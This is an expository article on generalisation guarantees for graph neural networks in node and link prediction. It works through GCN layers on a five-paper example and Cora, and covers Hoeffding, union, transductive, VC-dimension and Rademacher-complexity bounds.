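# Generalisation guarantees for node and link prediction on graphs

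## Graphs, message passing and what a guarantee promises

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between pairs of them. Models that learn on graphs usually have the right answers for part of the graph and must predict the rest. A generalisation guarantee is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the error in those predictions.

The standard small example is Cora, a collection of 2,708 machine-learning papers and the 5,429 citations between them. Each paper is labelled with one of seven topics, which Grimal (2012), in *Cora readme*, lists as neural networks, rule learning, reinforcement learning, probabilistic methods, theory, genetic algorithms and case-based methods. Each paper's features are a row of 1,433 zeros and ones. According to NetSet, an online collection of graph data, each digit marks whether a particular dictionary word occurs in the paper. Kipf and Welling (2016),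 in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave their model all the features and citations, but labels for only 20 papers per topic, or 140 papers in total (about 5%). The task is to predict the remaining labels.

In social networks, the task is often to predict links. Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov (2026), in *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation*, describe a system that ranks possible friends for users of the social network VK, on a graph of 194 million users and 28 billion friendships. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004), in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, gave the problem its usual form, which is to predict, from a snapshot of the network at one time, the links that will appear by a later time. They distinguish this from inferring links that already exist but are missing from the record, though both tasks make predictions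 about pairs of nodes.

The same notation covers both cases. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix X holds the features, one row per node. Of the n items, m have known labels and the other u = n − m do not.

### One layer, by hand

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's own vector with those of its neighbours. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave this scheme its general form, message passing, and showed that at least eight earlier models fit it. In each round, a node v with current vector h_v collects a sum of messages from its neighbours w,

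m_v = Σ_w M(h_v, h_w, e_vw),

where e_vw is any data attached to the link. The new vector is then U(h_v, m_v). Training sets the weights inside the functions M and U.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the version that most of the theory studies, because its layer is so simple:

H' = σ(S H W).

H has one row per node and starts out as X. W is a matrix of learned weights, the same for every node. The function σ acts on each entry separately; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. S is a fixed matrix that depends only on the graph, and it sets how much each node contributes to each other node. Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Different Statistical Perspectives for Understanding Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, give the two usual choices, with D the diagonal matrix of degrees (numbers of links) and I the identity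 matrix:

S_row = (D + I)^(−1) (A + I)

S_sym = (D + I)^(−1/2) (A + I) (D + I)^(−1/2)

Adding I makes every node its own neighbour, so the update includes the node's own features. The row version is then a plain average over a node and its neighbours. The symmetric version, which Kipf and Welling used, gives the pair i, j the weight 1/√((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)), where d_i is the degree of node i. A neighbour with many links therefore counts for less, and the weights in a row need not sum to 1.

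Take five papers a, b, c, d and e, with links a–b, a–c, b–c, c–d and d–e. There are two features: whether the paper contains the word "neuron" and whether it contains the word "genome". Let W have rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so that the first output is "neuron" minus "genome" and the second is the reverse. With ReLU as σ, one layer gives this:

| Paper | Features | Reads from | Plain average | Output with S_row | Output with S_sym |
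|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | a, b, c | (1, 0.33) | (0.67, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| b | (1, 0) | a, b, c | (1, 0.33) | (0.67, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| c | (1, 1) | a, b, c, d | (0.75, 0.50) | (0.25, 0) | (0.29, 0) |
| d | (0, 1) | c, d, e | (0.33, 1) | (0, 0.67) | (0, 0.74) |
| e | (0, 1) | d, e | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.91) |

Paper c contains both words, so on its own features it scores (0, 0), a tie. Two of its three neighbours are "neuron" papers, so the average over c and its neighbours favours "neuron", with (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75 for the first word and (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.50 for the second.

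A second layer would average these outputs again, so c would depend on all five papers. In general, a node's output after K layers depends on every node within K steps. On Cora, Kipf and Welling's two-layer model classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly. The same network without S, which uses only each paper's own words, classified 55.1% correctly. The mixing improves accuracy considerably, but it also makes the theory hard.

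### The shape of a guarantee

A loss function measures how wrong a single prediction is. The natural choice for classification is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training normally minimises cross-entropy instead, which is smoother but has no upper limit, and this complicates the bounds below. The training error R_m is the average loss on the m labelled items, and the test error R_u is the average loss on the u others. The generalisation gap is R_u − R_m.

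A good model needs both a low training error and a small gap, and the guarantees deal only with the gap. A program that picks one of Cora's seven topics at random is wrong about six times in seven on both labelled and unlabelled papers, so its gap is close to zero even though it is useless.

Nearly all of them have the same form:

With probability at least 1 − δ over a named source of randomness, test error ≤ training error + a term.

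The term normally shrinks as the number of labels grows, and increases as δ gets smaller or the set of possible predictors gets richer. The source of randomness matters at least as much as the term. It might be the draw of new data from some population, or only the choice of which nodes in a fixed graph carry labels. With δ = 0.05, the inequality may fail for one draw in twenty, and you can't tell from the theorem whether yours is one of them. Kipf and Welling's results illustrate how much the draw can matter. Their average accuracy over ten random splits of Cora was 80.1% with a standard error of 0.5, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points across single splits.

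A theorem of this form can be correct and still give no information about the error. If the right-hand side comes to 1.3, the theorem guarantees only that at most 130% of the predictions are wrong. A bound is called vacuous when it is at or above the largest value the error can take. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, report both vacuous and non-vacuous bounds for instructions to a language model that detects hate speech. For a handwritten instruction, their bound was 1.977 and the measured test error was 0.145. After they searched for an instruction that made the bound small, and used better prior information, the bound was 0.468 and the measured error was 0.112. The second bound is not vacuous, but it is still about four times the measured error.

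### One fixed predictor

The simplest guarantee is Hoeffding's bound, which covers a single predictor chosen before anyone looks at the labels. Suppose that the m labelled items are independent draws from one distribution and that every loss lies between 0 and C. Write R for the expected loss on a fresh draw, which here plays the part of the test error. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the bound in a few lines. Hoeffding's inequality states that, for any t > 0,

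E[exp(t m (R − R_m))] ≤ exp(m t² C² / 8).

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. So for any s > 0,

P(R − R_m > s) ≤ exp(m t² C² / 8 − m t s).

The number t is free, and t = 4s/C² makes the right-hand side smallest, at exp(−2 m s² / C²). Set this equal to δ and solve for s. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

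R ≤ R_m + C √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

For the 0-1 loss, C is 1. With δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.103 for 140 labels and 0.039 for 1,000 labels. Halving the term requires four times as many labels.

This is already useful for checking a finished model. Kipf and Welling measured their 81.5% accuracy on 1,000 papers whose labels they had kept out of training. If those papers were independent draws, the observed error of 18.5% would put the true error below 22.4% with 95% confidence, and the calculation doesn't use any property of the network.

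### Why a trained predictor needs more

Hoeffding's formula cannot be applied to the training error of a trained model. Suppose ten labelled papers each have one of two possible topics, and 1,024 candidate predictors each assign topics by coin toss. Every predictor has a true error of 0.5, but the chance that at least one matches all ten labels is about 63%. If training selects such a predictor, its training error is 0, and Hoeffding's formula with m = 10 would wrongly put its true error below 0.39.

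The bound was valid for each of the 1,024 predictors individually, but it failed for the one chosen by searching through them for the best score. Training is also such a search. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure to a step in the proof. Once the predictor depends on the sample, the individual losses are no longer independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

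The cheapest repair is to demand that the bound hold for all M candidates at once. The chance that at least one of M bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so each may fail with probability at most δ/M. This is the union bound, and it changes the formula only a little:

R ≤ R_m + C √( ln(M/δ) / (2m) ).

For the coin-tossers the added term is now 0.70, safely above the true error. Alquier attributes the ln M to having to learn which of the M predictors is best. It often increases the term only modestly. With 140 labels, going from one candidate to a thousand raises the term from 0.103 to 0.188.

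For a neural network, the term is large. Kipf and Welling's Cora model has 1,433 inputs, 16 hidden units and 7 outputs, so it has 1,433 × 16 + 16 × 7 = 23,040 weights. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, there are at most 2^737,280 different predictors, and ln M is about 511,000. With 140 labels the term is roughly 43, although the error cannot exceed 1. Getting the term below 1 would take more than 255,000 labelled papers, and Cora has only 2,708 papers. Yet the model classifies four out of five papers correctly. Counting bit patterns is one of the crudest ways to measure a class of predictors, and much of the theory consists of attempts to find a better one.

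### Why nodes are not independent samples

Everything so far assumed independent items, even for the fixed predictor. On a graph that assumption can fail before any training happens.

In the five-paper example, the layer computes the vectors for papers a and b from the same three papers, a, b and c, so it gives both the same vector, whatever words the papers contain. With S_row, removing only the word "neuron" from paper c changes four of the five vectors. The first output of a and of b drops from 0.67 to 0.33, that of c drops from 0.25 to 0, and the second output of d rises from 0.67 to 1.

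The overlap can be measured as a correlation if the links are held fixed and the papers' features are independent draws with equal variance. The plain averages for a and b then have correlation 1, those for a and c 0.87, and those for c and d 0.58. Papers a and d are not linked, but their averages have correlation 0.33 because both include c's features. Only the averages for a and e, and for b and e, have no features in common. With a second layer, these pairs overlap too, because every paper's output then depends on c's features.

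When items are correlated, the effective number of observations in Hoeffding's bound is smaller than m. If the 140 labelled papers formed seven isolated groups of 20, with every paper linked to all the others in its group, all 20 papers in a group would get the same vector. If they also shared a topic, the 140 losses would be seven losses, each counted twenty times, and the correct term would be 0.46 instead of 0.10.

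Wang, Guo and Ramon (2014), in *Learning from Networked Examples*, measure this loss by an effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give an equally accurate estimate. They assume that the underlying objects have independent features and that examples depend on each other only through the objects they share. If n examples all share one object, the effective size can be as low as 1. If every two examples overlap but no three share an object, it can still be n/2, so the effective size depends on how the examples overlap. For the five papers after one layer, the effective size is 2, which one can reach by keeping only a and e.

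Real networks overlap far more than this. Utushkin and colleagues report that two steps from a single user on VK's graph can reach tens of millions of others. A single new friendship can change so many users' vectors that the engineers recompute the vectors periodically instead of trying to trace the effects.

*Understanding Generalization in Node and Link Prediction* (Vasileiou, Stoll and Morris, 2025) criticises existing studies of node prediction for often treating nodes or links as independent samples and overlooking the correlations that the graph creates. The criticism is fair, but how much these correlations matter depends on what is random. Overlapping inputs cause problems when the features or the links are random. If the whole graph is fixed and only the choice of labelled nodes is random, a fixed predictor has a fixed loss at every node, so the overlap between a and b does not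 affect Hoeffding's argument. The labelled nodes are still not quite independent draws, because no node can be picked twice, but this dependence is much milder and can be handled well mathematically.

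## Inductive and transductive prediction

In 1982 Vladimir Vapnik formulated transduction, the problem of predicting labels in a fixed collection of items when only the choice of labelled items is random. *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir, 2011) defines the problem for n items, each with features and a label. From these, m items are drawn at random, with every subset of size m equally likely. The learner receives the features of all n items but the labels of only those m, and the test error R_u is measured only on the other u = n − m items.

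If the items are the nodes of a graph, the learner also sees every link. El-Yaniv and Pechyony (2014), in *Transductive Rademacher Complexity and its Applications*, describe the draw in three equivalent ways: picking m items one at a time without replacement, shuffling all n and taking the first m, or splitting the collection at random into parts of size m and u. They also allow items with identical features to have different labels. In the five-paper example, papers a and b get the same vector whatever the weights are, but the definition doesn't require them to share a topic. If their topics differ, the model will get one of them wrong.

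### Why dependent nodes do no harm here

In the earlier example of five papers, consider a classifier that is fixed in advance and errs only on paper c. There are ten ways to pick two papers to label. Four include c, which gives a training error of 1/2 and a test error of 0. The other six leave c among the three test papers, so the training error is 0 and the test error is 1/3. Both errors average 0.2 over the ten draws, which is the error on all five papers.

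This calculation depends only on the list of losses, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The overlap between the papers' inputs doesn't change how often c is one of the labelled papers. Derbeko and colleagues call the choice of training set "the only element of chance" in this setting.

A GNN with given weights also has a fixed list of losses if it takes the whole graph as input. *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a node's neighbourhood is then the same whichever nodes carry labels. Even the architecture may depend on the test nodes' features and links. El-Yaniv and Pechyony note that a transductive learner may choose its predictor class after seeing all the unlabelled points, whereas an inductive learner must fix it before seeing any data.

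Training does make the losses depend on the draw, because the weights depend on which labels the learner received. But this is the problem of the 1,024 coin-tossers, which would arise even if the graph had no links. *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (2026) therefore treats the transductive framework as the natural way to avoid the dependence that message passing creates.

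The theorem, however, applies only to one fixed set of nodes. With 140 labels on Cora, it bounds the error on the other 2,568 papers but not on a paper published next year, because the setting has no distribution from which such a paper could be drawn. Vapnik thought this limitation reasonable, since someone who only needs labels for a given set has little reason to solve the harder problem of finding a rule for every possible input. Derbeko and colleagues find this argument plausible, but add that no formal result shows transduction to be easier.

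### From training error to test error

Let R_n be the average loss over all n items. The total loss is the loss on the labelled items plus the loss on the others:

n R_n = m R_m + u R_u.

Solving for R_u and subtracting R_m gives

R_u − R_m = (n R_n − m R_m)/u − R_m = (n/u)(R_n − R_m).

In the five-paper example with c unlabelled, the right-hand side is (5/3)(0.2 − 0) = 1/3, as it should be.

For a fixed predictor, R_n is a constant, so only R_m needs a probability bound. The factor n/u is there because the training and test errors move in opposite directions. If the draw puts easy papers in the training set, the hard ones are left in the test set. In their survey, Vasileiou and colleagues contrast this setting, where both errors are random, with inductive theory, which compares a random training error with an unknown constant.

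Suppose someone writes a keyword rule for Cora's seven topics before seeing any labels, and we want to bound the difference between its error on 140 randomly chosen papers and its error on the other 2,568. The papers are drawn without replacement, so the draws are not quite independent and Hoeffding's bound needs a new justification. Bardenet and Maillard (2015), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, recall Hoeffding's own result that the expected value of any convex function of the sample's sum is at most as large without replacement as with it. The exponential function in the proof of Hoeffding's bound is convex, so the same bound holds without replacement.

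To cover deviations in both directions, give each direction half of δ, which replaces ln(1/δ) by ln(2/δ). With δ = 0.05 and m = 140,

|R_n − R_m| ≤ √( ln(40) / 280 ) = 0.115.

Multiplying by n/u = 2,708/2,568 = 1.055 gives |R_u − R_m| ≤ 0.121.

This ignores a real advantage of sampling without replacement, which is that every draw leaves fewer papers to be uncertain about. Once all n papers are in the sample, its average is exactly R_n. Serfling proved in 1974 that the bound on |R_n − R_m| can be multiplied by √(1 − (m − 1)/n). Bardenet and Maillard improved the factor slightly for samples of more than half the collection, to √((1 − m/n)(1 + 1/m)). For 140 papers the result falls only from 0.121 to 0.118, but the saving grows with the labelled share:

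| Labelled papers m | Test papers u | Bound on the gap, Hoeffding | Bound on the gap, without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 2,568 | 0.121 | 0.118 |
| 1,354 | 1,354 | 0.074 | 0.052 |
| 2,568 | 140 | 0.518 | 0.118 |

The first and last rows of the final column agree because the bound is symmetric in m and u. Combining the identity with Serfling's factor gives, for m up to n/2,

|R_u − R_m| ≤ √( (1/m + 1/u) · ((u + 1)/u) · ln(2/δ) / 2 ).

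The bound depends mostly on the smaller of the two sets. An accurate estimate of R_n is of little help if the test set contains only a handful of papers, since the average error on them can still be far from R_n. El-Yaniv and Pechyony bound the difference between test and training error without using R_n as an intermediate step, and their inequality also gives 0.118 for these numbers.

So if the keyword rule gets 28 of the 140 papers wrong, or 20%, its error on the rest lies between 8% and 32% with 95% confidence. This interval is still loose, because the bound has to hold for any list of losses between 0 and 1. If a rule errs on exactly a fifth of all 2,708 papers, R_u − R_m has a standard deviation of 0.035, so by the normal approximation it is within 0.068 of zero in 95% of draws.

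Vapnik's original bound avoids some of the slack by computing the exact tail of the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the number of errors that fall in the training set when it is sampled at random without replacement. Derbeko and colleagues remark that the bound has no simple formula and that a computer has to tabulate it.

As u grows with m fixed, the formula approaches Hoeffding's bound for independent draws, but the two bounds still have different meanings. Yang (2026) warns in *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* that inductive and transductive results can have rates of the same form under different probability models. Even on VK's vast friendship graph, a transductive bound would apply only to existing users.

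### Other ways of drawing the labels

Tang and Liu (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning and its Applications*, call the procedure above random splitting and distinguish it from a second setting of Vapnik's, random sampling. In random sampling the items themselves are random, drawn as a sequence of n from some distribution. The learner sees the features of all n items but the labels of only the first m. In their example, someone has a collection of labelled images and later adds new, unlabelled ones. The learner trains on both and then labels the new images. This is still transductive, because the learner has the test features during training.

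If the items are independent draws from one distribution, a bound for random splitting also holds for random sampling with the same confidence, provided that the bound does not depend on which items make up the collection (Vapnik's condition). This is because, given the collection without its order, every order is equally likely, so the first m items are a uniformly random subset. The bound then fails with probability at most δ for each possible collection, and therefore also overall.

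The argument assumes only that all orders are equally likely. This assumption, called exchangeability, is weaker than independence. Citation networks violate even this when papers are ordered by publication date, because topics go in and out of fashion and early papers have had more time to collect citations. The theorem therefore does not apply if the labelled papers are the oldest ones.

Random sampling is easy to confuse with semi-supervised learning, which also combines labelled and unlabelled data. El-Yaniv and Pechyony distinguish the two by their aim, which in semi-supervised learning is to use the unlabelled examples to find a rule for examples the learner has not seen. Common usage is looser. For example, Kipf and Welling use "semi-supervised" in their title, although their Cora experiment is transductive.

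A third procedure reveals each node's label independently with probability p. It suits a network whose users each decide for themselves whether to fill in a profile. The number of revealed labels, m, is random, but once m is known the procedure is equivalent to random splitting, because every set of m nodes has the same probability, p^m (1 − p)^(n − m), of being the labelled set. The formula therefore applies with the observed value of m, provided that at least one node has a label and at least one does not.

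If each node in Cora is labelled independently with probability p = 140/2,708, the number of labelled nodes averages 140 and lies between about 117 and 163 in 95% of cases. Over that range, the bound on the gap falls from 0.128 to 0.110. The reduction fails if the probability differs between nodes, for example because users with many friends are more likely to fill in their profiles, since the labelled nodes are then a biased sample.

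### Three meanings of "inductive"

*Graph Representation Learning and Its Applications to Integer-valued Parameter Estimation* (2026) draws the usual distinction between transductive and inductive learning. In transductive learning, message passing during training uses the test nodes' features and links but not their labels. In inductive learning, the model receives the test nodes only at prediction time. But researchers use "inductive" for at least three different tasks, and each needs its own assumptions.

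**New graphs from one distribution.** In their work on node and link prediction, Vasileiou and colleagues train a model on several labelled graphs and study its expected loss on nodes of unseen graphs from the same distribution. They treat nodes of different graphs as independent and allow any dependence between nodes of the same graph. This is close to ordinary learning theory, with whole graphs as the independent samples.

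The expected loss has competing definitions. The survey by Vasileiou and colleagues describes one framework that draws independent triples, each consisting of a graph, a node and a label, and another that fixes a single graph and draws pairs of a node and a label from it. If the second framework draws nodes uniformly and every node has a fixed label, its expected loss is R_n, so a bound on it applies only to the nodes of that one graph.

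Training on one large graph and predicting on another is harder to formalise. Keriven and Viegas (2026), in *A theory of inductive node-level generalization from a single large graph*, find no consensus on how to do it. They start from a random graph model, which gives a distribution over labelled graphs for every size n. For each predictor they take the expected average loss on a graph of size n, and they keep only the predictors for which this loss converges as n grows. They treat the limit as the true error. The convergence condition is relatively weak, but for some random graph models it may exclude every predictor. This approach replaces the random split with an assumed model of how the graph arose, which a user with only one graph can't easily check.

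**New nodes joining the same graph.** *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning with Graph Embeddings* (2016) uses "inductive" for prediction on instances that were not in the graph at training time. Suppose a sixth paper, f, is added after training. It contains only the word "genome" and cites paper c. The one-layer model with S_row can compute a vector for f. But the average for c now covers five papers instead of four, so it changes from (0.75, 0.50) to (0.60, 0.60). The output for c changes from (0.25, 0) to (0, 0), which turns a prediction of "neuron" into a tie.

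The arrival therefore affects old nodes as well as new ones. With S_sym, the output of d also changes, because the weight between c and d depends on how many links c has. The transductive guarantee covers predictions on the graph as it was before the arrival. Tang and Liu require the graph to be static, with no nodes added over time, when random splitting is used for node classification. A guarantee for f itself would need assumptions about the words in new papers and about which old papers they cite.

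Test features can be hidden during training even when the whole graph exists from the start. The experimenter removes the test nodes and their links before training and puts them back for prediction. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (Khosla, 2026) uses this protocol to study whether an attacker can find out which nodes a model was trained on. That question is hard to pose in the transductive setting, because every node is part of the training input.

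Hiding the test nodes changes the neighbourhoods of the training nodes. If the training graph on Cora contained only 140 randomly chosen papers and the citations among them, about 14 of the 5,429 citations would remain on average, and most of the papers would have no neighbours. The neighbourhoods in the training graph also depend on which nodes the experimenter picked. Khosla shows that this dependence breaks exchangeability between training and test nodes, even when the experimenter picks nodes uniformly at random.

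The transductive argument still holds in part, provided the training error is computed on the full graph, with the test nodes back in place. For given weights, the losses on the full graph are a fixed list, and a random split of that list satisfies the bound above. The bound doesn't apply to the training error computed on the reduced graph during optimisation. The difference between the two errors can matter in practice. In Khosla's experiments, giving a trained model access to the links between training and test nodes at prediction time raised test accuracy and narrowed the gap.

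### Labels per class, tuning and visible test links

Standard practice on Cora breaks the definition of random splitting at the first step. A uniform draw of 140 papers would almost never produce exactly 20 from each topic, as in Kipf and Welling's split. (Nor could anyone carry out such a draw on unlabelled papers without first finding out their topics.) The effect can be larger than the bound allows. Cora has 818 neural-network papers. Consider a classifier that recognises the six other topics perfectly and misses every neural-network paper:

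- Its training error is 20/140 = 0.143 in every draw.
- Its test error is 798/2,568 = 0.311 in every draw.

The gap is 0.168 each time, although the bound of 0.118 should fail in at most one draw in twenty. The bound is correct, but it doesn't apply to this way of drawing labels. If the 20 papers in each topic are drawn uniformly from that topic, one can apply the bound to each topic separately and weight the results by the number of test papers in each. The samples are then small, so the term for each topic has to be between 0.38 and 0.40 for all seven bounds to hold together with 95% confidence.

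Tuning on a validation set fits the definition if the trained models are treated as fixed. Suppose an experimenter trains 100 models with different settings on the labels of 140 random papers, then draws 500 of the remaining 2,568 papers at random and keeps the model with the lowest error on them. All 100 models are fixed before this second draw, which is another random split, of 2,568 papers into 500 and 2,068.

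Derbeko and colleagues prove a bound that covers the choice among candidate models. Each candidate receives a share of δ before the draw, and with M equal shares the one-sided term contains ln M + ln(1/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). The term is 0.061 for a single model and 0.097 for the best of 100. If the experimenter also picks the best of 200 training epochs for each setting, there are 20,000 candidates and the term is 0.127. The candidates must not depend on the validation labels. Retraining the chosen model on all 640 labels produces a new model that was not among the candidates, so the bound does not apply to it.

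Links to test nodes cause the most confusion between the two settings. A transductive learner may use them, since the transductive setting withholds only the test nodes' labels. Using them becomes data leakage when someone presents the resulting accuracy as evidence about nodes that were absent from training.

Leaking test nodes into training can raise or lower a model's measured performance. *Same Graph Cross-Task Transfer in GNNs* (2026) reports lower performance on all its datasets when test nodes are hidden during training. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) found the reverse in Bitcoin fraud detection. The study compared two versions of GraphSAGE, a GNN designed to work on unseen nodes, using the same architecture, settings and random seeds. One version saw the full graph of 203,769 nodes during training, including test nodes from a later period, and the other saw only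 the 136,265 nodes of the training period. They were scored on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught and has a maximum of 1. The average F1 over ten seeds was 0.294 with the full graph and 0.689 with the restricted one.

The study's explanation is that the later nodes' features had already shifted, so message passing mixed misleading data into the training nodes' vectors. The performance of both versions collapsed late in the test period, which suggests that the shift itself was the larger problem. The transductive bound would not have covered either version, because it assumes a uniformly random split and the nodes were split by date.

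## Bounds from the richness of the predictor class

The union bound allows for training by holding for all M candidates at once. Most theory does the same for a GNN's whole predictor class. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled nodes,

R_u(h) − R_m(h) ≤ a term, for every h in the class.

This is called uniform convergence, and proving it needs no knowledge of how training works.

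A GNN's weights can take infinitely many values, but on a fixed graph with two topics it can produce at most 2^n different labellings of the n nodes, and often far fewer. For the five papers, consider one layer that scores each paper by S_row X w, where w holds two weights, and predicts "neuron" or "genome" from the sign. The averages order the papers from most "neuron" to most "genome" as a and b (tied), c, d, e. Leaving aside ties in the score, every choice of w either gives all five papers the same topic or splits this order at one point, with one topic on each side, so only 8 of the 32 labellings are possible. Without the graph, d and e would also be tied and only 6 would be possible, so message passing can make a class richer as well as poorer.

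### VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of nodes that it can label in every possible way. In the example, this dimension is 2. The layer can give papers a and e all four combinations of topics, but it cannot label a, c and e "neuron", "genome", "neuron". By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d labellings of n nodes, which for small d is far below the 2^n possible labellings.

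Esser, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar (2021), in *Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks*, calculated what this gives for a GCN. For ReLU networks they put the VC dimension at no more than the rank of S (its number of linearly independent rows) or the width of the last hidden layer, whichever is smaller. Their bound on R_n − R_m is then

√( (8/m) · ( d ln(em) + ln(4/δ) ) ).

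With Kipf and Welling's 16 hidden units, 140 labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.4. With 140 labels, it is below 1 only if the hidden width d is at most 2. If the hidden layer is wide, the bound depends on the rank of S instead of d, and for common random graph models that rank is of order n. The bound is then of order √(n ln m / m), which is vacuous because n is larger than m.

The formula should not include the width. The proof treats the input to the last layer as fixed and considers only changes to the last layer's weights, but training changes the earlier weights too. For a linear two-layer network with a single hidden unit, the corresponding formula gives a dimension of 1. But on the five papers, the product of the two layers' weights can be any pair of numbers, so the network can label a and e in all four ways and its dimension is at least 2. The limit set by the rank of S is sound,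 because the last layer multiplies by S and so all output vectors lie in a space of that dimension. The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that VC dimension gives only trivial bounds here.

### Matching random signs

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random noise. El-Yaniv and Pechyony adapted it to the transductive setting by giving each node i a random sign σ_i with three possible values: +1 with probability p, −1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise, where p = mu/n². For a set V of output vectors, the complexity is

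Rad(V) = (1/m + 1/u) · E[ max over v in V of Σ_i σ_i v_i ].

The signs take three values because the proof compares the actual split with a second, independent one. A node in the test set of the first split and the training set of the second contributes its loss times (1/m + 1/u). A node that moves the other way contributes minus that amount, and a node in the same set in both splits contributes zero. Each kind of move has probability p = (m/n)(u/n). On Cora with 140 labels, p is 0.049, so about 90% of the signs are zero.

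With two of the five papers labelled, p is 6/25 = 0.24 and the factor in front is 5/6. If the class contains all 32 labellings, the best v copies every nonzero sign, so the sum equals the number of nonzero signs. That number averages 5 × 0.48 = 2.4, and the complexity is 2. The same calculation gives exactly 2 for any m and u. Smaller classes do worse at matching the signs:

| Class on the five papers | Labellings | Complexity |
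|---|---|---|
| One fixed labelling | 1 | 0 |
| Same topic for every paper | 2 | 1.00 |
| The layer S_row X w | 8 | 1.64 |
| Everything | 32 | 2.00 |

These values are high because there are only five papers. On Cora with 140 labels, the class of predictors that give every paper the same topic has complexity 0.10, while the class of all labellings stays at 2.

El-Yaniv and Pechyony's theorem is for two topics, coded as +1 and −1. It uses a margin γ: the margin training error R_m^γ also charges a partial loss for correct predictions whose score is below γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every predictor that the algorithm could output,

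R_u ≤ R_m^γ + Rad/γ + c (1/m + 1/u) √min(m, u) + √( (s/2) (1/m + 1/u) ln(1/δ) ),

where c is just under 5.05 and s is close to 1 for large samples. If Cora had two topics, the last two terms would be 0.45 and 0.11 with 140 labels. They add up to 0.56, which is more than the error rate of a coin toss, before the class has contributed anything. Bringing the first of them down to 0.1 would take about 2,500 labels in a much larger collection.

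### The bound for a GCN

Esser and colleagues bounded this complexity for GCNs with K layers. Their layers add a learned bias to the output, with absolute values summing to at most β. The number ω limits ‖W‖_∞, the largest sum of absolute values in a row of each weight matrix, and F is the number of features. For an activation such as ReLU, whose output never changes faster than its input, the theorem states

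Rad ≤ 2β · n²/(mu) · Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} (2ω‖S‖_∞)^k + ω √(2/F) · (2ω‖S‖_∞)^K · ‖SX‖_{2→∞} · √(ln n).

The factor n²/(mu) is 20.4 on Cora, and its minimum is 4, reached when half the nodes have labels. It comes entirely from the biases, so it disappears for the plain layer σ(S H W), where β = 0.

‖S‖_∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of S. It limits how much one layer can amplify the largest value in its input, and the bound contains one factor of ‖S‖_∞ for each layer.

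SX contains the features after one round of averaging, and ‖SX‖_{2→∞} is the length of its longest column. For the five papers with S_row, this length is 1.64, compared with 1.73 for the raw features. The graph and the features interact only through this factor. If neighbours have feature values of opposite sign, averaging cancels them and shortens the column.

The powers of ‖S‖_∞ grow quickly on graphs with hubs. In a star with one central node linked to 50 leaves, symmetric normalisation assigns the hub a weight of 1/51 on itself and 1/√(51 × 2) on each leaf, so the hub's row sums to 4.97. The last column of the table gives the largest row sum of S³, which is the amplification that three rounds of mixing can actually produce.

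| Choice of S | ‖S‖_∞ | ‖S‖_∞ cubed | Largest row sum of S³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + I, no normalisation | 51 | 132,651 | 2,801 |
| S_sym | 4.97 | 123 | 3.98 |
| S_row | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Esser and colleagues use this factor to explain why normalisation helps. Without normalisation, the bound grows like the K-th power of the largest degree, and with S_sym it grows like the K-th power of √(largest degree / smallest degree). The table supports the direction of the effect but not its size. For S_sym, 3.98 would be enough, but the bound uses 123 because multiplying layer by layer assumes that every layer's output is largest everywhere at once.

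The apparent advantage of S_row over S_sym is less certain. Row sums measure how much a node takes in, but complexity also depends on how widely a node's value spreads. If 10 of the star's 51 nodes are labelled, a class whose outputs are zero except at the hub, where they range from −1 to 1, has complexity 0.039. Applying S_row once gives every leaf half of the hub's value and raises the complexity about fivefold, to 0.20, although ‖S_row‖_∞ is 1 and the proof allows a factor of at most 2 per layer. The error in the proof is that it takes ‖S‖_∞ outside the sum over neighbours, as if all neighbours had the same value. The theorem may still be true as stated, since the bound is loose in other places, but the proof does not establish it beyond one layer.

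### Does the bound shrink as the graph grows?

Tang and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Generalization of Graph Neural Networks*, object that the bound grows with the graph and so gives no reasonable guarantee for graphs with millions of nodes. The formula does grow with n. If 5% of the nodes are labelled at every size, n²/(mu) stays at 21, but √(ln n) keeps rising and ‖SX‖_{2→∞} can grow as fast as √n. If the number of labels stays at 140, n²/(mu) reaches about 7,100 for a million nodes.

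Much of this is avoidable because all nodes share the same bias, so the random signs in the bias term largely cancel. The expected size of their sum is at most √(2pn). In their proof, Esser and colleagues instead add up the absolute values of the signs, and then drop the factor p. For a single layer on Cora, keeping the cancellation reduces the bias term from 41β to 0.12β.

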